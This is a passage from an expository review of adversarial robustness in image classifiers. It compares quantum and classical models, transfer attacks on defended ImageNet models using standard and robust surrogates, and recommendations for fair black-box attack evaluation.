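3. a quantum classifier with re-upload encoding, which multiplies each pixel value by a trained weight and uses the result as a rotation angle, at several points in the circuit;
4. a classical "Fourier network", which adds up sines and cosines of weighted pixel values.

The Fourier network is a useful control because its scores, like those of a re-upload classifier, are sums of sines and cosines. Images made by running PGD on the Fourier network at ε = 0.1 lowered the re-upload classifier's accuracy by about 50 points. The amplitude classifier resisted images made on all the other models, but direct PGD sharply lowered its accuracy, as it did for every other model.

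The amplitude classifier also differed from West and colleagues' in two ways. Adversarial images made by attacking it did not fool the classical networks, and the changes to the images looked like scattered noise instead of meaningful shapes. The images and circuits were different, so these results do not refute the earlier observations, but neither the asymmetry nor the meaningful changes seem to be general properties of quantum classifiers.

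Wendlinger and colleagues calculated Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a model's output can change for a given l2 change to the image. The bound was 73.11 for the re-upload classifier, 25.38 for the Fourier network and 20.24 for the convolutional network. Penalizing large input weights during training reduced the re-upload classifier's bound to as little as 13.50 after the same number of training rounds, and made the classifier more resistant to adversarial images transferred from the Fourier network. A low bound is evidence of robustness because it applies to every possible attack, but a model with a high bound may still be robust.

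Conversely, a model can be more robust to direct attack without being more resistant to transferred examples. In *RobQuNNs*, El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with small quantum circuits. They report up to 60% higher robustness on MNIST under direct attack, but no special resistance to adversarial examples from a classical network, whichever circuit they used.

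Even a gain under direct attack may not come from the quantum part. Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *QShield*, added a quantum branch and random input noise to a ResNet-18. Standard attacks with default settings succeeded less often against this hybrid than against the plain network in 94 of 96 comparisons. Against 30 attacks adapted to the design, the hybrid's average advantage in worst-case robust accuracy was only 2.7 to 7.2 points. A classical network trained with the same noise was equally robust. The quantum circuit could not have helped much, because the design erased all information about the image before the circuit received its input.

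West and colleagues had no comparable control. A classical model could serve as one if it used the same products of pixel pairs as their formula for the scores and were trained in the same way. If images from ConvNet also failed to fool that model, the cause would be the model's simple form, not quantum computing.

### From simulation to a quantum processor

In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) attacked a four-qubit classifier that labels network traffic as normal or as part of a denial-of-service attack. They made FGSM examples on a simulation of the classifier and submitted them to IBM's Fez quantum processor, with 50 samples at each perturbation limit ε. The inputs are angles between 0 and π, so ε = 0.30 is 9.5% of the range.

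| ε | Attack success in simulation | Attack success on Fez | 95% interval on Fez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 28% | 17% to 42% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 74% | 60% to 84% |

Fez classified all 50 unaltered samples correctly, so hardware errors alone are unlikely to explain the successes. The surrogate was a simulation of the same trained model rather than a classical network, so this test was much closer to a white-box attack than West and colleagues' test. The processor's noise did not protect the classifier. Simulated noise made a similar classifier easier to fool, raising attack success from 33.3% to 53.3% at the highest noise level while accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

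These results may not extend to deeper circuits. Ajmal and colleagues' circuit has 12 two-qubit operations, or up to 42 after conversion for the processor, while the ten-qubit QVC200 has 1,800. West and colleagues judged their circuits too deep for the hardware of 2022, and in their simulations one common type of noise severely reduced QVC200's accuracy even without an attack.

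## ImageNet defenses under attack from surrogate models

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need the target's parameters, which many real attackers don't have. A good AutoAttack score would be more useful if it also predicted resistance to attackers who lack them. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy tested whether it does in *RobustBlack* (2024, revised February 2026), by running 14 black-box attacks on nine defended ImageNet models from RobustBench and comparing the results with AutoAttack's. They used AutoAttack only as a white-box baseline, running it directly on each target, and did not transfer its images.

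The models that did best under AutoAttack were also hard to fool without access to their parameters. But AutoAttack's ranking did not show which of the best models was hardest to fool this way, and the results depended heavily on which surrogate was used.

### Nine targets and 14 attacks

All the attacks were untargeted and used RobustBench's usual ImageNet limit of ε = 4/255 and its 5,000 test images. Djilani and colleagues measured success as the share of images on which an attack changes the model's answer, so images that the model misclassifies from the start don't automatically count as successes. This is why AutoAttack's success rate against one ResNet-18 is 50.53%, not the 74.68% you would get by subtracting the model's robust accuracy of 25.32% from 100%.

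The three weakest targets are ResNets from 2020 with ordinary adversarial training. The next weakest is ViT-S, a small vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another). Four larger models, the transformers Swin-B and Swin-L and the convolutional networks ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L, combine adversarial training with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. The ninth target mixes a robust network with a standard one.

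Ten of the attacks are pure transfer attacks. Most used a standard WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate and took ten steps of size 2/255. Square Attack and SignFlip use no surrogate and query the target up to 1,000 times. SignFlip's queries return only the predicted label. BASES and TREMBA combine surrogates with queries.

### How attacks built for transfer differ from AutoAttack

Unlike a white-box attack, which only has to fool the model it runs on, a transfer attack has to fool a model the attacker cannot inspect, so it is designed to avoid changes that exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks, most of them with a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255. The table gives the success rates of four of them.

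| Attack | On the surrogate | On a standard VGG-16 | On a standard vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |

I-FGSM is PGD without a random start. All four attacks succeed almost every time on the surrogate, so white-box testing cannot distinguish them. However, MEF fools the transformer nine times as often as I-FGSM.

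MI-FGSM adds momentum. At each step it updates a running total of past gradients,

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries and μ is usually 1. It then moves each pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of g. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 0.3, then 0.2, then −0.1. I-FGSM would reverse direction at the third step, but the running total is still 0.4, so MI-FGSM continues upward. A brief reversal is more likely to be peculiar to the surrogate than a direction that persists. APGD uses momentum too, but to climb the loss of the model it is attacking.

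VMI-FGSM also samples gradients at nearby images to steady the direction, and MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high under small changes to the image. Other attacks alter the input. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, and Admix blends in a little of another image. TI-FGSM smooths the gradient across neighboring pixels, which makes the attack less sensitive to small shifts.

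A third approach is to use several surrogates. LGV gets them cheaply by retraining one network at a high learning rate and saving 40 versions of its weights along the way. BASES attacks ten separate networks together by maximizing

Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(x + δ),

where Lᵢ is the loss of surrogate i and wᵢ its weight. It submits the resulting image to the target, adjusts the weights according to the answer, and repeats this up to 20 times. (An appendix to *RobustBlack* describes BASES as a boundary attack, which conflicts with the paper's main text and listed settings.) TREMBA trains a generator on its surrogates to turn a short code into an image change, then searches for a good code with about 4,000 queries to the target.

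### Standard surrogates against robust targets

These attacks work well on undefended models. LGV succeeded on 87.39% of images against a standard ResNet-50, but on only 2.17% against the ResNet-18 from 2020. The difference in architecture explains little of this gap, because in another comparison, between two ResNet-50s, LGV's success rate was 90.11% on the standard one and 1.33% on the adversarially trained one.

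The table shows success rates in percent against the nine defended models. MI-FGSM and LGV are pure transfer attacks.

| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES | TREMBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 1.28 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 4.06 | 20.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 1.68 | 2.92 | 2.83 | 3.56 | 16.05 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 1.34 | 2.58 | 2.35 | 3.22 | 15.09 |
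| ViT-S | 34.76 | 0.89 | 1.53 | 1.55 | 1.54 | not given |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 8.90 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 8.71 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 8.65 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 8.56 |
| Robust and standard mixture | 25.48 | 2.03 | 2.57 | 4.77 | 2.94 | not given |

AutoAttack's success rate is a rough upper bound on a black-box attacker's success rate, as long as the target doesn't mask its gradients. The ten pure transfer attacks fall far below that bound. On Swin-L, the best of them succeeded on 1.14% of images.

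Square Attack gets much closer, reaching between a third and two fifths of AutoAttack's success rate. It also ranks the seven models with available results in the same order as AutoAttack. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because AutoAttack includes a longer version of Square Attack, and the last four models differ by only 0.34 points under Square Attack alone.

Like AutoAttack, the other attacks fool the four large models less often than the three ResNets, but they don't consistently separate models within either group. MI-FGSM, for example, fooled ResNet-50 more often than ResNet-18, although ResNet-50 is more robust under AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues conclude that large-scale data augmentation is the best defense against black-box attacks. Their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, because the models with the most augmentation are also larger and had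 more pretraining.

Raising the perturbation limit to ε = 16/255 made the attacks more successful, but most still failed. LGV succeeded on about 15% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 4.84% against Swin-L, while TREMBA succeeded on 32.67% and 16.41%.

The text of *RobustBlack* also reports that adversarial training cut Square Attack's success rate on a ResNet-50 from 79.04% to 16.06%. The 16.06% matches the detailed results, but the 79.04% isn't in any of the tables. Another passage gives 79% as Square Attack's success rate at ε = 16/255 with twice the queries, so the 79.04% and 16.06% may come from different tests.

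### A defense with a standard half

The mixture, a version of MixedNUTS, is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Among the nine targets, it ranks second by robust accuracy (58.50%, behind Swin-L's 59.56%) and first by AutoAttack's success rate. Yet all 12 surrogate-based attacks fooled it more often than they fooled Swin-L, and BASES fooled it nearly four times as often. MI-FGSM and BASES also fooled it more often than they fooled any of the ResNets from 2020.

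Djilani and colleagues suggest that the standard half is responsible, since images made on standard surrogates transfer well to standard networks. Suppose a mixture averaged the probabilities from its two halves. On an attacked image, the robust half might give the correct class 60% and a wrong class 20%, while the standard half gives them 2% and 96%. The averages are 31% and 58%, so the mixture misclassifies the image even though its robust half is right. MixedNUTS uses a more complicated rule than averaging, and attacks on it seldom succeed, so the robust half probably still determines the prediction in most cases.

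The exception changes the order of the models, but AutoAttack's 25.48% is still a ceiling, far above BASES's 4.77%. A buyer who used AutoAttack to choose between Swin-L and the mixture would have been right that both were hard to fool, but would not have known that the mixture was easier to fool with standard surrogates.

### Robust surrogates

Attackers can also download robust models from RobustBench and use them as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with a robust WideResNet-101-2 and compared it with a standard network of the same architecture. For BASES and TREMBA, they also used a robust Swin-B. The table shows success rates in percent, first with standard surrogates and then with robust ones.

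| Target | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 51.62 → 15.96 | 87.39 → 81.34 | 81.08 → 17.94 | 89.56 → 67.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 → 12.44 | 2.17 → 2.78 | 2.36 → 11.95 | 4.06 → 10.58 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.60 → 9.67 | 1.05 → 1.60 | 1.16 → 12.02 | 1.47 → 4.94 |
| Robust and standard mixture | 2.00 → 7.59 | 2.57 → 4.90 | 4.77 → 11.77 | 2.94 → 5.33 |
| Swin-L | 0.51 → 8.94 | 1.10 → 1.57 | 1.26 → 12.55 | 1.25 → 4.40 |

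Over all 11 attacks that Djilani and colleagues repeated, robust surrogates raised success against the four defended targets by about 6.5 points on average and lowered it against the undefended target by about 35 points. They also found, on 1,000 images, that the gradients of robust targets agreed better with those of robust surrogates, even when the architectures were very different.

MI-FGSM with one robust surrogate succeeded on 8.94% of images against Swin-L without querying the model, while Square Attack succeeded on 8.65% using up to 1,000 queries per image. As with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a test that used only standard surrogates would have made Swin-L look almost immune to transfer attacks.

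With robust surrogates, eight of the 11 attacks fooled the mixture less often than they fooled Swin-L, including BASES, the strongest attack on both. The mixture's apparent weakness therefore matters mainly against an attacker who has only standard surrogates. An attacker who could choose would use a robust one and find the two defenses about equally hard to fool.

BASES had an advantage on three of the targets, because the group that designed the Swin-B surrogate also made two of them, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, and the third is a mixture that contains a Swin-L. BASES beat MI-FGSM by 2.4 to 4.2 points on these three, but did half a point worse on ResNet-18, which comes from a different group. Most of the improvement from 1.26% to 12.55% on Swin-L probably comes from the surrogates' robustness, but a few points may come from their relationship to the target.

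LGV hardly benefited from a robust surrogate because its retraining destroys the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues found 0% robust accuracy in each of the ten retrained versions they checked. GHOST, which makes random changes to the surrogate's connections without retraining it, preserved an average robust accuracy of 51.54%. Using a robust surrogate raised GHOST's success rate on Swin-L from 0.53% to 8.16%. LGV still worked so well on the undefended ResNet-50 because retraining had turned its robust surrogate into an ordinary one.

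Even with robust surrogates, the best attack on Swin-L had a success rate of 12.55%, less than half of AutoAttack's. But Djilani and colleagues report each attack separately, and an attacker could try several on every image. If the attacks fool different images, the combined rate would be higher.

### Do robust surrogates also work better on undefended models?

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached a different conclusion about undefended targets. They took 36 architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They chose small models from four families as surrogates and eight larger architectures as targets, then made adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

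| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Both studies found that robust surrogates work much better than standard ones on robust targets. The studies differed on standard targets, where robust surrogates did 6.3 points better in Awad and colleagues' tests but far worse in *RobustBlack*.

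The most likely reason is that Awad and colleagues' surrogates were much less robust. They were trained with an ε of only 2/255. Under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, the four surrogates kept between 7% and 14% accuracy, while the GHOST versions of Djilani and colleagues' surrogate kept about half under AutoAttack. A little adversarial training may remove a network's most peculiar features while leaving many that standard networks share. More adversarial training could remove the shared features too, and then the surrogate would no longer help against standard targets.

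The attacks and perturbation limits also differed. Awad and colleagues used MIG, which combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 versions of the image, from almost black to full brightness. Their limit, ε, was four times as large as Djilani and colleagues'. To settle the question, someone would have to vary the surrogate's robustness while keeping the attack, the limit and the targets fixed.

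The 13.16% is also weak evidence about strong defenses. The attack's perturbation limit was eight times the one used to train the targets, and a direct PGD attack at only 5/255 left all 36 adversarially trained models with less than 13% accuracy. Awad and colleagues warn that publishing robust models could make other models less secure. That risk is real, since attacks built on robust surrogates transfer better to robust targets, but the strongest attack at 4/255 still failed on more than 87% of images against the best defenses.

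The proposed explanation for this effect is that the models respond to different image features. On a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while the standard version responded to feather texture and the background. Changes to the parts of an object might well fool more kinds of model than changes to texture would. However, a few example images are weak evidence for a general mechanism, and some standard surrogates also transferred well to larger models from the same family.

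### What a fair transfer test must report

Success rates for transfer attacks are hard to compare between studies, partly because researchers count success differently. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer, even if the target would have made the same error without an attack. By this measure, I-FGSM succeeded on 39.7% of images against an adversarially trained model, but most of these were probably such errors. The change from one attack to another is more informative. Replacing I-FGSM with MEF raised the success rate by only 7.9 points on this model, compared with 60.9 points on the standard vision transformer.

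The attack DRA achieved the best result against that adversarially trained model, 70.8%. DRA first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the distribution of real images. The result fits Djilani and colleagues' finding that the choice of surrogate strongly affects how well an attack transfers.

A fair comparison must also give every attack the same resources. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) classified 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and what data the attacker has. They then rechecked a published result in which ODS-RGF, using four surrogates, needed an average of 1,242 queries, while Square Attack, using none, needed 2,317. When they gave Square Attack the same surrogates, by trying transferred images first and running Square Attack only where those failed, it needed 117 queries.

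They also recommend comparing attacks by running time rather than by number of steps. In a test of targeted attacks, SMI-FGSM looked slightly better than MIDI-FGSM after 100 steps, but MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast and did better when both had the same time. An attack should run until its success on the target levels off, since success on the surrogate reaches 100% almost at once and is a poor guide to success on the target. The surrogate's loss is no better a guide, since on one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps while the surrogate's loss kept rising.

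Easy tests can also hide differences between attacks. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend small limits, robust targets and targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting how much computation an attack uses, using current versions of standard models, and saving the attacked images as ordinary image files before testing them. Saving rounds each pixel value to a whole level, which can remove very small changes.

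*RobustBlack* meets two of the main requirements, a small perturbation limit and strong target models, but it has no targeted attacks. Ten steps seem to have been enough for its transfer attacks, since at ε = 16/255, increasing MI-FGSM from 10 to 50 steps raised its success on Swin-L only from 3.43% to 3.61%.

The query-based attacks were probably given too few queries. Square Attack ran with a fifth of the queries it uses in AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible, but doubling them raised TREMBA's success on Swin-L from 16.41% to 20.46% at the larger limit. Their results may understate what an attacker could do with more queries and access to the model's scores.

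### Defending only against public surrogates

The studies above test models designed to resist white-box attacks. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to resist a weaker attacker, who can use any public model as a surrogate but cannot train a new one or query the target repeatedly. They assume that keeping the parameters secret and watching for suspicious queries will stop other attackers.

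The defender trains one network to minimize

L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢL(f(xᵢ), y),

where xᵢ is the image made by the i-th combination of surrogate and attack, and πᵢ is that combination's weight. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the attacked images depend only on the public models and not on the network in training.

Sitawarin and colleagues first treated the problem as a game with four public models. If the defender trains a separate network against each model and chooses among the networks at random, the best strategy gives 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained against all four models did much better, with 90.4% to 96.3% accuracy depending on the surrogate. They found that the most important factor in choosing surrogates for training was how each had been trained (normally, against one of two kinds of adversarial change, or against image corruption). Training against one surrogate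 of each type was enough to protect against many others.

They tested the defense with 24 public models and 11 attacks, and reported accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations. These are the ImageNet results:

| Model | No attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef lost less than two points of ordinary accuracy and kept far more accuracy under attack than the adversarially trained model. Transfer attacks did much less damage to the three ResNets in *RobustBlack*, which come from the same 2020 study as that model. The tests were different, but one reason may be that Sitawarin and colleagues tried 12 robust surrogates and reported the worst result.

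PubDef would probably score poorly on AutoAttack, because its training doesn't prepare it for attacks that use its own gradients. A poor AutoAttack score therefore doesn't prove that a model is easy to fool with attacks transferred from public models. But PubDef's protection depends on its assumptions about the attacker. Someone who stole its parameters, or had enough data and computing power to train a close copy, could make attacks that its training didn't cover.
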